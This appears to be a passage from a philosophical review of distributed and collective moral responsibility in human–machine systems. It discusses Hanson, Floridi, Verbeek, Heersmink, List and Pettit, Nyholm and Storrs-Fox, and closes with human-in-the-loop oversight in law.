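One compromise is to call the rope causally responsible for the rescue and the rescuers both causally and morally responsible. Hanson admits that the rope's part is easy to tell apart from the rescuers', but, relying on Johnson and Powers, he thinks the compromise fails for computers.

Hanson gives the example of Tierra, a program that a biologist wrote to simulate evolution. It began with a digital "creature", a piece of code 80 instructions long that copied itself, and the program favoured descendants that used less processor time. With no further human input, small parasites appeared that used larger creatures' code. Some hosts became immune, and new parasites then got past the immunity. The biologist could not predict these developments. Hanson argues that if Eurotransplant used a program that learned in this way, it would eventually be impossible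 to work out which part of the system had done what, and the only option would be to hold the whole system responsible.

Another option would be to ask whether people acted reasonably, given what they knew, when they decided to let an unpredictable program rank patients and when they decided to keep using it. Even without machine learning, the morally difficult part of ranking patients is less the calculation than the choice of how much a long wait should count against a better match. That choice still belongs to the people who set the rule, even if a computer applies it thousands of times.

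Hanson expects critics to say that contributions are hard to separate only in practice. He answers that people already treat individuals as undivided wholes. Genes, childhood, training and momentary impulses all affect what someone does, but nobody tries to divide the blame among them. This is his best argument, because it shows that such treatment can be sensible. But a person can understand a criticism and change her behaviour, whatever caused it, whereas a driver and a car together can respond to criticism only if the driver does.

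Hanson also claims that joint responsibility explains why responsibility grows with power. He imagines a girl who learns to ride a bicycle, later drives a car, and eventually becomes President of the United States, able to order a nuclear attack. She is the same person throughout and should be careful in all three roles, so Hanson thinks moral individualism cannot explain why her responsibility increases so much. On his view, there are three different subjects, and the woman with nuclear weapons can do far more damage than the girl on a bicycle. But a person's duties can depend on things that aren't part of her. A lifeguard watching fifty swimmers has more responsibility than one watching two, though the swimmers are not part of the lifeguard. In Hanson's own story, the father addresses his warning about the car to his daughter alone, not to the daughter and the car as a joint subject.

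Agency in the strong sense requires intentions, and Hanson argues that wholes can have them too. He says that nobody can intend to jump across the Grand Canyon, because nobody can do it. Walking a tightrope is possible only with a rope, so he places the intention in the walker and the rope together, though only the walker has a will. But people do seem able to intend the impossible when they don't know it is impossible. Someone walking home may intend to unlock her front door even though she has left the key at the office. Her intention requires her to believe that she has the key, which she can do without having it. So the tightrope example doesn't establish an intention beyond the walker's own, which a defender of system agency needs.

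### Punishing a driver and a car

Moral individualists often object that nobody punishes machines. Hanson replies that punishment cannot show who is responsible, because responsibility has to be decided first. A court, for example, decides whether a defendant is guilty before it considers the sentence.

He is right about the order, but the objection does not depend on it. Sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in water, and people still explain "soluble" by saying what would happen if someone did. A moral individualist can similarly say that a responsible person is one whom it would make sense to blame or punish, whether or not anyone does.

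Hanson also points out that people reward and punish many things they don't consider morally responsible, including laboratory rats, small children and dogs. In the Middle Ages people flogged or destroyed bells that had summoned crowds to an uprising. These cases show that punishment is an unreliable sign of responsibility. But they weaken his point at the start of the article that people may blame computers and that blame generally marks moral responsibility. If people also blame badly made tools without thinking them responsible, as he later says, their blaming a computer proves little about its responsibility.

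Hanson's most original reply is that people do punish combinations of a person and an object, by separating the two. A parent takes a toy from a child who is misusing it, and a court suspends a reckless driver's licence. Hanson interprets these punishments as aimed at the relationship between person and object, because the offence would not have happened without the toy or the car. When the object is too big to take away, such as a sandbox, the parent removes the child instead.

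Heersmink calls this a valuable insight but replies that only the human suffers from the separation, since the car does not care whether anyone drives it. The terms of a suspension also count against Hanson's view. A suspended driver may not drive any car, even a neighbour's, but the neighbour may drive the suspended driver's car, which is what one would expect if the court meant to punish the driver.

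### Floridi's bank card

Luciano Floridi was more interested in systems with thousands of participants, most of whom never meet. *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (Floridi, 2012) defines distributed morality as moral action that results from interactions that are morally neutral or negligible in themselves. The participants may be people, programs or a mixture. Because some of them may have no mind, Floridi judges actions by how they affect the recipients rather than by the intentions behind them.

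He thinks that most small actions fall below the threshold for making a moral difference. One speeding driver usually harms nobody, because the rest of the traffic makes up for it, and one small gift may change nothing. Enough small actions together can cross the threshold and do good or harm.

One of his examples is a credit card from the Co-operative Bank in Britain. The bank gave the customer's chosen charity £15 when an account was opened, £2.50 if the customer used it within six months, and 25p for every £100 spent. For a customer who used the card promptly and spent £2,000, the charity received:

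£15 + £2.50 + (20 × £0.25) = £22.50

Only £5 of this came from spending. The cards linked to Oxfam raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007, which would take about 133,000 such customers.

Floridi explains the idea by comparing it with distributed knowledge in logic. One person knows only that either the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it. Another knows only that the car is not in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has the car, but the two pieces of information together imply it. Floridi says the pair, considered as one larger agent, knows it.

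Heersmink objects that the bank's donations are "cumulative, not emergent", because the total is exactly the sum of the individual amounts. In the garage example, by contrast, neither person holds half of the conclusion. For a real case of this kind, Heersmink cites a study by Harris and colleagues of an elderly couple trying to recall a show from their honeymoon. Each remembered a few details, such as that one show was a musical and that an actor called John Hanson was in it, and these led them to the title, *Desert Song*, which neither could recall at first.

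The objection shows that Floridi chose a poor comparison, but his main claim can survive it, because a sum can cross a threshold. Ten thousand payments of 25p come to £2,500, which may pay for something that no single payment could. A more serious problem is that the bank's scheme fits Floridi's definition poorly. He says he is not concerned with cases that reduce to individual human actions that already have a moral character, but someone at the bank decided to set up a scheme that would benefit charities, and that decision was hardly neutral. The customers' purchases may have been negligible, but the good result was the purpose of the scheme. His briefer example of overused common land fits the definition better, because each farmer adds an animal for ordinary reasons and nobody plans to ruin the pasture.

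### Making everyone responsible by default

Someone may still need to answer for a bad result that nobody intended. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, proposes a procedure modelled on how neural networks are trained, in which a program sends information about an error backwards to adjust the connections that produced it. One first identifies the harmful result, then everyone and everything whose actions caused it. Each is fully responsible by default, regardless of intention, unless they show that they were not involved. The participants then change what they do, and the process repeats until the result is acceptable.

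Floridi's account resembles strict liability, the legal rule that someone may have to pay for damage without being at fault. He stresses that responsibility stays with the individual agents rather than moving to the network, whereas Hanson assigns it to the whole. Floridi also goes further than Hanson, because on his account a program could be responsible in its own right, though in a sense that requires much less than Hanson's. His agents need only regulate their own actions, interact and learn from their interactions, and he thinks some artificial agents can do this.

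Two Dutch court cases illustrate the procedure. Cyclists in the Netherlands may ride two abreast but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled that when a third cyclist joins a pair, all three are fully responsible, because any of them can easily correct the situation. In 1931, when a fourth boat moored alongside three others on a river where three was the limit, the same court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to correct the situation.

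The cases support Floridi's claim that courts can sensibly divide responsibility for something that no participant did alone. But the two rulings differ because of what each person could have done about the problem, which moral individualists would also ask about. The default of full responsibility therefore determines who has to offer an excuse without changing which excuses are accepted.

Floridi admits that it can seem unfair to hold people responsible for what they did not intend. He replies that some cases are simply tragic, and that in the others everyone would know the rule in advance, as Dutch cyclists do, so it would prevent harm more than it would punish. He also recognises that the rule could make cautious people more cautious while reckless ones rely on them. These are sensible points about a policy, whose effect on harm could be tested, but they bear less on whether anyone deserves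 blame. The missing altitude trend on the Aegis displays resulted partly from small and mostly defensible decisions at RCA and in the Navy. Floridi's rule would have given each person who made those decisions a reason to speak up, even if none of them was culpable.

### Verbeek's ultrasound scan

The philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek uses the example of ultrasound to argue that moral agency is spread across people and things. A scan shows parents an enlarged picture of the fetus, apparently separate from the mother's body. It may also reveal the sex, so they can start using a name. Verbeek thinks this gives the fetus a kind of personhood. The scan can also show signs of conditions such as Down's syndrome or heart disease, which make the fetus a possible patient and mean the parents must decide whether to continue the pregnancy. He concludes that such decisions come from people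 and technology together, though he doesn't think the technology forces anyone to decide in a particular way.

Heersmink agrees that the scan deeply influences the decision but says that the parents make it. Information flows only from the screen to the parents, who then think about it. In his terms, the scan is embedded in their moral reasoning but not part of it, a distinction he takes from the debate over Otto's notebook. The technician might be more closely integrated with the scanner they operate.

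Heersmink also accuses Verbeek of "moral bloat", or attributing moral agency to far too many objects. Verbeek holds that morality is always a hybrid of people and things, but Heersmink objects that people make many moral decisions without any technology, such as whether to forgive a friend. He suggests that theories of distributed morality need explicit criteria for what counts as part of the system, as theories of the extended mind have.

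Verbeek's example does show that a machine can create a moral decision where there was none before. The people who design scanners and the hospitals that offer scans are therefore responsible for choices such as how they present an uncertain finding, whether or not the scanner shares in anyone's agency.

### Heersmink's division of agency from responsibility

Heersmink describes how tools could be more closely integrated into moral thinking. Someone facing a hard choice may list the considerations for and against, then reread and revise the list. Another tool is the ethical matrix, a table with a row for each group that a technology affects and columns for well-being, autonomy and justice. Filling it in helps people consider more than they could hold in mind. Because the user both writes and reads them, such tools can extend moral reasoning, whereas a professional code of ethics written by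 someone else only supports it.

Heersmink's argument for treating a person and a familiar tool as one extended agent starts from the body. The whole body acts, even though intentions form in the front part of the brain, and a blind man who has used a cane for years treats it much as he treats his hand. Yet Heersmink holds that only the human who controls an extended agent can be responsible for what it does, because only a being with feelings can be rewarded or punished.

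Heersmink's position requires rejecting Hanson's first premise, that responsibility lies with the subject that carried out the act. Heersmink holds that the man with the cane acts as an extended agent, but that the man alone is responsible. This position is a little unstable. If we shouldn't single out the brain as the agent because brain and body form a unit, one could ask why we should single out the organism as responsible when organism and cane also form a unit. Heersmink can reply that blame must fall on someone who can feel and respond to it. That is a good reason, but it makes the extended agent unnecessary for settling questions of blame, since asking what the man did with his cane gives the same answer.

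Heersmink's view is more useful when a tool fails. He imagines a navigation team whose ship hits a rock. If a sailor had failed to calibrate an alidade, the sailor, the navigator and the captain might share the responsibility, depending on naval policy. If the alidade malfunctioned, he thinks it reasonable to blame none of them. But Hutchins's fieldwork suggests that a plotter who ignored unusually large triangles on the chart could be at fault even when the instrument caused the first error. Whoever maintained the alidade might also have to explain why it failed. Heersmink's rule correctly excludes the instrument from responsibility, but identifying everyone responsible requires knowledge of the whole system.

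### Devices that create or weaken a moral agent

A tool may also affect whether its user is fit to be held responsible. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, consider AI extenders, adaptive tools that perform part of a person's thinking. They distinguish using an extender from working alongside a machine. Because the extender is not autonomous, it and the person form one extended agent rather than collaborating.

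They assume that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate in light of moral reasons, and be motivated and able to act on that deliberation. For each condition, they imagine one device that enables a user to meet it and another that prevents the user from meeting it.

| Condition | Device that helps | Device that harms |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | A shirt that helps Mari, who has a severe personality disorder, to control her impulses | An assistant that plans Reko's days until he no longer makes his own choices |
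| Moral deliberation | A helmet that tells Riku what other people are feeling, which he cannot read for himself | A memory aid that shows Jari vivid events that never happened |
| Motivation and ability to act | A pump that lifts Lisa's mood when depression stops her from acting | A "moral enhancer" that leaves Sari doing right without caring about it |

These are thought experiments, although the technology for many of the devices already exists. They show how a device could matter to responsibility, but trials would be needed to establish whether a real one does. Telakivi and colleagues suspect that motivation would be harder to supply than impulse control or help with recognising emotions.

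Telakivi and colleagues notice that people are likely to describe the two cases differently, even though each consists of a person and a device that takes over part of his thinking. It seems natural to say that Riku and his helmet together make up a moral agent. But it seems more natural to say that Reko is a moral agent whom his assistant is obstructing than to say that the two make up a defective one. Telakivi and colleagues suggest that the agent includes whatever gives someone the capacities of a moral agent, while anything that suppresses those capacities is an outside influence.

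This captures the intuition, but if one decides that the helmet is part of Riku because it makes him responsible, one can't then argue that he is responsible because the helmet is part of him. A simpler description fits both cases. The helmet gives Riku information that he can use, and the assistant takes decisions away from Reko. This doesn't require deciding whether either device is part of its user, just as a driver who needs glasses can be blamed for hitting a cyclist whom she could see with them on, whether or not the glasses are part of her. Telakivi and colleagues cite a similar point by Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, that the main questions about responsibility and manipulation stay the same whether such devices count as parts of their users or as influences on them.

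The cases also raise questions about credit. Telakivi and colleagues describe Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates when he becomes anxious. A watch that detects early signs of anxiety and suggests ways to calm down makes it much easier for him to behave well. Most people stay calm at training without great effort, and the watch helps Ilari meet the same ordinary expectations, so the fact that he now needs less effort may not be a reason to praise him less.

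Reko's responsibility is harder to judge. He chose to use the assistant, so he may be partly responsible for what followed if he knew the risk. Telakivi and colleagues point out that such devices can be addictive, that people lose abilities they leave to a machine, and that a technology becomes difficult to refuse once everyday life depends on it. Each of these makes it less reasonable to say that Reko could simply have switched the assistant off, and makes its designers more responsible if they knew he would find it hard to stop.

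## Whether a human-machine system can be a group agent, 2005 to 2026

Reko's assistant serves one person, whereas an airline or a control room contains many people as well as machines. People already blame companies for things that no employee did alone. If a company can be an agent and be responsible for what it does, perhaps a crew and its equipment can too. Hanson argued from the fact that an act needed every part of a whole. The comparison with companies is a better basis for defending system agency because it starts from what an agent must be able to do.

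Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) repeats an example from Philip Pettit. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, yet nobody bore legal responsibility to an extent that seemed to match the harm. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap. He adds that wanting to close such a gap is not enough, since a hurricane is not to blame for damage merely because people bear little responsibility for it. One has to show first that the company is the sort of thing that can bear responsibility.

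### What an agent needs, and what a responsible agent needs

List and Pettit set out their theory of group agents in a 2011 book. On their account, an agent must have:

- states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs;
- states that motivate it, which serve as its goals;
- the capacity to act on both, pursuing its goals in line with its beliefs.

For List, whether something is an agent does not depend on what it is made of. He recognises biological, electronic and social "hardware", and regards a company as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people. He expects new technology to blur the boundaries between these kinds of hardware. On his view, a system of people and machines can therefore be an agent, provided it is organised in the right way.

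These conditions, though, require little more than agency in the weak sense of goal-directed control. Pettit imagines a robot that wanders around a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket, and this robot meets the conditions.

List and Pettit ask for more before anyone can hold a group responsible:

- **Moral agency:** it can judge its options right or wrong and respond to those judgements.
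- **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to make them, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control:** it can choose between its options.

A dog has goals but lacks moral agency, and a person whom others have kept in ignorance may lack the knowledge needed for moral responsibility. List thinks well-organised companies can have moral agency because they have compliance departments and ethics committees that judge what the company may do. An outsider can object to a company's decision on moral grounds and get an answer on those grounds. Pettit calls such a group "conversable".

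List argues that a company's beliefs are not just shorthand for its managers' beliefs, because economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. If we need a property to explain something, he argues, we are provisionally justified in thinking that the property is real. He applies this only to some collectives and excludes, for example, workers on strike, who act together but are still individual agents.

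It is harder to say whether a ship's crew is a group agent. Blomberg reports that critics can explain a navigation team by what its members do and how they communicate, and can say that the plotter is the one who knows the ship's position. On that account, nothing is left for the team's own agency to explain. Rupert raised related doubts in 2005. List and Pettit's best reply is a result about voting, which shows how a group's view can differ from its members' views.

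### How a team can accept what most of its members reject

A hypothetical air-defence team has three assessors. Under its standing rule, an aircraft counts as hostile if and only if it is sending no civilian code and is descending. Each assessor judges whether each condition is met, then applies the rule to decide whether the aircraft is hostile.

| | No civilian code? | Descending? | Hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|
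| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent, even though each assessor's are consistent. The team holds, by two votes to one on each point, that there is no civilian code, that the aircraft is descending, and that it is not hostile. But under the team's own rule, a descending aircraft with no civilian code is hostile.

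The team could vote only on the conclusion and stand down. But if headquarters then asked for its reasons, the team could give none that made sense, because a majority accepts each of the two reasons for firing, though not the same majority. The team could instead vote on the two reasons and let the rule supply the conclusion. Its views would then be consistent, but it would conclude that the aircraft is hostile, which Ben and Cara both deny.

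A team can even reach a conclusion that none of its assessors believes. Suppose the rule also requires that the aircraft has ignored warnings, and each assessor doubts a different one of the three facts. The assessors accept each fact by two votes to one, so a team that reasons from the facts will call the aircraft hostile.

List mentions this possibility and the general results behind it. He accepts that the members' attitudes, taken together, fix the group's attitudes. But the group's view on a question does not depend only on what its members think about that question. To predict whether this team will fire, one has to know the assessors' reasons and the procedure that combines them, rather than whether they think the aircraft is hostile. List and Pettit take this as evidence that the group is an agent distinct from its members. It may also be unfair to hold Ben and Cara responsible for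 acting on a judgement they rejected.

The result shows that a group's verdict can be independent of its members' verdicts, but it is less persuasive as evidence of a mind. The assessors could be replaced with three pairs of sensors and a circuit that takes the majority on each reading and sounds an alarm if both come out positive. The alarm would sometimes sound when only one pair of sensors would have triggered it. The pattern comes from the order in which the answers are combined, and it doesn't require people. List could accept the circuit as part of a very simple agent, but most people who wonder whether a crew is an agent mean a richer kind of agent.

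Somebody also chose the procedure, and that choice affects how often the team makes each kind of mistake. Suppose each assessor answers each question correctly four times out of five, independently of the others. If an aircraft has no civilian code and is descending, a team that votes on the questions will call it hostile about 80 per cent of the time, and a team that votes on the conclusion will do so about 70 per cent of the time. If the aircraft is a climbing airliner with its code switched on, the team that votes on the questions will wrongly call it hostile about 1.1 per cent of the time, and the team that votes on the conclusion about 0.5 per cent. Whoever decided that the team should vote on the questions accepted more than twice as many mistakes of this second kind in return for missing fewer attackers.

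List holds that individuals share responsibility for what a group does if they knowingly carried out the act, authorised it or designed the organisation. But he doubts that their shares will always add up to as much responsibility as the harm seems to warrant. In *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019), he argues that a group's responsibility does not reduce to that of individuals, and that this supports corporate liability in civil and even criminal law.

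Crews in action seldom vote. The captain of the Vincennes took reports and then decided, so the final judgement was his own. The voting result applies better to a company board, or to a set of programs that pool their outputs.

### Shared intentions without an extra agent

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains acting together without adding a group agent. Take the driver and passenger looking for their friend's street. On his account, they share an intention to find it if:

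- each intends that the two of them find the street;
- each intends that they do so because of both their intentions, and by way of plans that fit together;
- all of this is common knowledge between them.

The driver's and passenger's plans need not be identical, but they must be compatible. They are compatible if the passenger plans to read out the turns and the driver plans to follow them. If the driver secretly planned to ignore the map and follow the road signs, the plans would clash and there would be no shared intention, even if they reached their destination. Everything on the list is an attitude of either the driver or the passenger, so the two can act jointly without forming a third agent.

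Butterfill (2016), in *Planning for Collective Agency*, describes interconnected planning, in which each person's plans concern the other's plans as well as the surroundings and the goal. A phone map does not plan in this way, because it responds to the car's position and not to the driver's plans. When the car leaves the route, the map recalculates the way to its set destination. This looks a little like adjusting to someone else's plan, but the map would recalculate in the same way if the driver had changed her mind, missed the turning or fallen asleep.

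A more capable machine, such as an AI agent, might do better because it can keep a record of what its user is trying to do, notice that a step would interfere with it, and ask. If an intention is whatever plays a certain role in guiding behaviour, such an agent may well have intentions that fit with its user's. Common knowledge is harder to achieve, because the user also has to know what the agent is going to do. Sarter and Woods found that experienced pilots often did not know this about a much simpler machine.

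Other theories of shared intention exclude machines at an earlier step. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together take on commitments that entitle each to the other's performance, so a machine could take part only if it could have obligations. John Searle treats the ability to form "we" intentions as a basic biological capacity, which a machine would lack however well it cooperated.

Butterfill contrasts interconnected planning with parallel planning, in which each participant plans the whole joint activity. For example, two people carrying a sofa round a corner may each make a single plan for moving both ends. Software can do this, since a program that plans a robot's movements can plan the human's as well.

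There may be no single threshold for collective agency, because different kinds require different capacities of the participants. Birds in a flock coordinate by adjusting to their neighbours, people carrying a sofa need beliefs and goals, and business partners who have made promises need to understand obligation. A person and a machine could therefore qualify for a simple kind while failing to qualify for a demanding one. This makes the question easier to answer but the answer less significant, because coordination like a flock's is not enough to make a group blameworthy.

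### Machines under supervision

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) begins with two crashes from 2016. On February 14, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google said it clearly bore some responsibility. In May, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the car. Tesla expressed sympathy but stressed that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their cars.

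Philosophers who worry about a responsibility gap tend to picture self-driving cars as acting on their own, which Nyholm thinks overstates the cars' independence. He distinguishes several kinds of agency. A self-driving car pursues goals in response to its surroundings, within rules such as traffic laws, and under the supervision of people who can stop or modify it. It lacks what he calls responsible agency, which includes understanding criticism and either defending one's conduct or changing it.

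Nyholm compares a self-driving car to a small child. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If her father tells her to rake the leaves and checks that she does it properly, the two are collaborating, even though she does nearly all the work. The two cases differ in who set the goal. Because people choose where a car goes and how it should drive, Nyholm classes its driving as collaboration too. If an adult and a child rob a bank together on the adult's initiative, with the child holding the gun, we blame the adult. He argues that when we assign blame, we should likewise look for the people who start, supervise and manage what a machine does.

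Critics answer that supervision is not enough for acting together. On Bratman's account, both parties would have to intend that they drive home together. But a car can do its job if its only goal is to reach an address and the passenger aims to use it to get there. It is simpler to say that the passenger is using the car, as a police officer uses a dog. People already have standards for this kind of use. A trainer must prepare the dog properly and warn its handler of the risks, and the handler must not set it on bystanders. If everyone has taken proper care and the dog still bites someone, it may just be an accident.

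The critics seem right about the word "collaboration", but an investigator following either their view or Nyholm's would look to much the same people. Nyholm suggests asking who can stop the car, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch how it behaves, and who broadly understands how it works. The answers may be different people. An owner can stop the car, while the manufacturer decides how it drives and learns from thousands of other cars. Nyholm does not try to settle how to divide responsibility between them.

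Nyholm's argument depends on people actually supervising the machine. He mentions Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's objection that crashes are too rare for drivers to stay alert enough to prevent them. Bainbridge made the same point about people watching a process in which almost nothing happens. A driver who could take over in principle, but not in the two seconds available, can do little real supervising. Nyholm accepts that real gaps in responsibility could open if people lost control of their machines, but says he is discussing systems that they can still control.

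One contrast he drew in 2017 was that a car cannot discuss the reasons for what it does. That contrast is weaker now, because AI agents built on language models give reasons, respond to criticism and revise their plans, so they pass that test at least outwardly. A fluent answer does not settle whether they understand the criticism.

### The case against responsible hybrids

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that a robot could have every capacity that moral agency requires, including real understanding, and still not be responsible, because of how it was made. They rely on Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends on an agent's history. If a surgeon implanted ruthless ambitions in a woman overnight, she might reason as well as anyone, but it would seem wrong to blame her as we would blame someone who had become ruthless over the years. Hakli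 and Mäkelä think that engineering does something similar to every robot.

*Designing responsible agents*, a reply to Hakli and Mäkelä, contends that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. The surgeon case seems persuasive in large part because the surgeon overrode the values the woman used to have, and a robot has no earlier self to override. If being designed were enough to excuse an agent, it would also excuse companies, whose founders write their purposes into a charter. Hakli and Mäkelä can accept that consequence because, as List notes, they argue against the responsibility of collective agents as well as robots. Someone who wants to blame companies but not robots could say that a company's members can rewrite the charter.

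Hakli and Mäkelä also reject the idea that a person and a robot could together form a responsible agent, with the robot carrying part of the responsibility. They argue that if robots can't be moral agents, robots can't be partly responsible either. This answers the suggestion that moral agency comes in degrees, so that a machine with a little of it deserves some of the blame. Telakivi and colleagues, who include Hakli and Mäkelä, point out that the capacities behind moral agency come in degrees, but that most philosophers think responsibility begins only above a threshold. On that view, a machine below the threshold bears no responsibility.

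On List and Pettit's view, a company can be responsible over and above its employees. A group of humans and machines might therefore be responsible as a whole even if its machines bear none of the responsibility, and the conditional claim does not rule this out. Hakli and Mäkelä also reject this possibility, but they need a separate argument to do so.

### Groups with artificial members

Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, argues that a group of humans and AI agents can be culpable for some of its actions. He imagines a future Boeing in which AI agents work as engineers, inspectors and managers. An agent can be culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters, and he thinks a company has one because its human members do. Some philosophers add that blame requires something like feeling, which a company could also get only from its human members. Replacing some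 of these people with AI would not remove the company's moral grasp. But Storrs-Fox holds that a group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that grasp to the action, which requires people who are in a position to influence it. A company could have an admirable ethics committee and still not be culpable for a decision by its AI agents that no person could influence.

List had considered a similar worry about companies, that they respond to moral reasons only because their members do. He replied that it doesn't matter how a group responds to moral reasons, as long as it does. On his view, a mixed group could therefore in principle get its moral judgement from its machines.

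Storrs-Fox argues that the human members may not form a group that could be blamed instead. The left-handed employees of a company don't form an agent, because they have no goals of their own and coordinate only as part of the larger company. If AI agents took over all the right-handed employees' jobs, the left-handed ones would be no better organised than before. This argument is good when the remaining people are scattered, but weaker when they sit together on a board, since boards meet, set goals and make decisions.

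Storrs-Fox concludes that AI agents should, as far as possible, act only as members of mixed groups, so that there is something to hold responsible. List argues that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the systems or their legal representatives are fit to be held responsible. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also questions whether an agreement to transfer liability can fill a responsibility gap unless there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. That seems right about blame, because a contract can settle who pays for a crash without making anyone guilty of it.

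In 2025, Telakivi and colleagues wrote that the responsibility of extended agents remained an open question, which they treated separately from the question about collectives of people and AI. A workshop in Oxford that July addressed such collectives. The programme, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), listed a talk by Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed group can be blameworthy and one by Toni Erskine on distinguishing human, institutional and synthetic moral agents. Hakli, Mäkelä and Kamil Mamak were scheduled to speak on how working with AI affects a person's criminal responsibility, under the title "Guilty, but less". In legal scholarship, *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?* (2023) examines whether the law could attribute actions to a combination of people and algorithms as a collective actor, and whether accountability should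 then be centralised or distributed.

### A bridge, a cockpit and a pharmacy

Whether a particular system meets the conditions for group agency depends heavily on which definition one picks. The third system in the table is an invented pharmacy whose owner directs forty AI agents.

| | Agency (List and Pettit) | Responsibility (List and Pettit) | Shared intention (Bratman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation team | Met, if the team includes those who steer | Moral agency doubtful | Met by most of the sailors, not by the instruments |
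| Airline cockpit | Met on routine flights, in doubt during a mode error | Knowledge fails during a mode error | Met by the two pilots, not by the automation |
| One person with forty AI agents | Met easily | Moral agency disputed, control weak | Common knowledge fails |

The Palau's navigators had a chart that represented the ship's position and a goal of keeping her in the channel. But a navigation team only advises. An officer orders the turns and a helmsman makes them, so a group that can act on the team's beliefs has to include the rest of the bridge. The team also produced results that differed from every individual input. When three bearing lines formed a triangle and the plotter marked the middle, the mark lay on none of the lines. Unlike the verdict that no assessor believed, this position was one the plotter himself accepted, which makes it easier for a critic to explain it without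 attributing a belief to the team.

The team had no way to consider collectively whether the ship *ought* to enter the harbour, so its moral agency is doubtful, though the Navy as a whole might qualify as a moral agent. The sailors fit Bratman's conditions much better, since most of them presumably meant to bring the ship in together and knew that the others did too. A bored bearing taker who cared only about reading out digits would not meet those conditions, though he could still do his part of the computation perfectly well.

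The cockpit's goals make it hard to treat as a group agent. List says that a group agent needs some rationality as a whole. Before the Strasbourg crash, the pilot apparently wanted a gentle descent while the automation was set to a much steeper one. The cockpit can be described as having two conflicting goals, or one goal that it carried out badly, and the three conditions don't determine which. Poor execution wouldn't rule out agency, since a person who presses the wrong button is still an agent. The failure of knowledge is clearer. The cockpit had the mode information on a display, but the pilots evidently didn't take it in, and they were the only parts of the system that could have judged the descent dangerous and changed it for that reason. In judging the pilots, an inquiry would already have to decide whether a display in front of a busy pilot counts as "reasonable access" to information.

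A pharmacist who sells medicines by post tells her agents to cut delivery costs. Some compare carriers, some combine parcels and some answer complaints. Each night, one of them merges the proposals and places the orders. After a month, parcels to remote villages are arriving three days late, and a customer runs out of heart medicine. The delay came from combining cheaper carriers with fuller vans, though no agent proposed slowing those deliveries. Each week the pharmacist sees a page of totals, which shows costs falling.

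This system meets List and Pettit's conditions for agency more easily than the navigation team does. It keeps records, pursues a goal and acts on both every night without waiting for anyone. It doesn't meet Bratman's conditions, because the pharmacist doesn't know what most of the agents are planning.

Philosophers would disagree about whether the system is a moral agent. For List, that would depend on whether it can recognise that a late heart medicine matters more than a late shampoo and act on the difference, which it might be able to do. Hakli and Mäkelä would say the system cannot be responsible, whatever it recognises. For Storrs-Fox, the question is whether the pharmacist's moral understanding could have influenced the decision. In one sense it could have, because she could have asked for a report on delays. But if he means that she must have had a real opportunity to notice this particular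 problem, it probably couldn't have.

His reason for wanting to blame a mixed group is weaker here than at Boeing. The only human member is already an agent, so the question of whether the people in the system form one doesn't arise. She set the goal, chose to read only the totals, and could have told the agents never to delay a prescription.

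## Laws that rely on a human to check automated decisions, 2016 to 2026

A lawmaker worried about the mail-order pharmacy could require someone to approve each night's orders before the agents place them. This is component-level oversight, in which a designated person checks or overrides a machine's individual outputs. European law relies on it heavily. It appeals partly because there is always a particular person to ask, so nobody has to decide whether the pharmacist and her agents form a group agent. But the rule protects customers only if that person notices that the heart medicine will be late, and Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people are bad at this kind of monitoring.

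### In, on and in command of the loop

The loop is a machine's repeating cycle of taking in data and producing an output. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual terms: a human *in* the loop takes part in the cycle, a human *on* the loop supervises it and steps in only when necessary, and a human *in command* decides at a higher level how the machine will function. At a bank, a clerk who sees a credit score and then decides on the loan is in the loop. A supervisor who watches automatic approvals and can halt them is on the loop. The director who decides whether the bank should use scores at all is in command.

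Writers don't apply these terms consistently. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend a human in the loop for clinical decisions and a human on the loop for work such as detecting financial fraud. But their example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a program's safety predictions in a clinical trial, and most people would say this researcher is in the loop.

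Chiodo and colleagues propose asking how much difference the person can make to the result. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine from the theory of computation. This is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and carry on with the answer. Here the outside source is the human. If *m* is the machine's calculation, *h* the human's judgement and *x* the case, there are three possibilities:

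- **Trivial monitoring:** the result is *m(x)* or nothing, because the human can only stop the machine.
- **Endpoint action:** the result is *h(m(x))*, because the machine does its part and the human finishes the job.
- **Involved interaction:** the human and the machine pass the work back and forth, with no limit fixed in advance.

Their example is a route planner. In trivial monitoring, the driver takes the suggested route or ignores it. In an endpoint action, she picks from several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient. In an involved interaction, she tells the program she wants to visit her sibling. The program asks when she is travelling and what she needs to bring, and may suggest the train.

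Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety, because the human has more chances to spot a problem before the final output. But it makes the result harder to predict. They also argue that making such a system easier for people to interpret makes it harder to attribute responsibility clearly.

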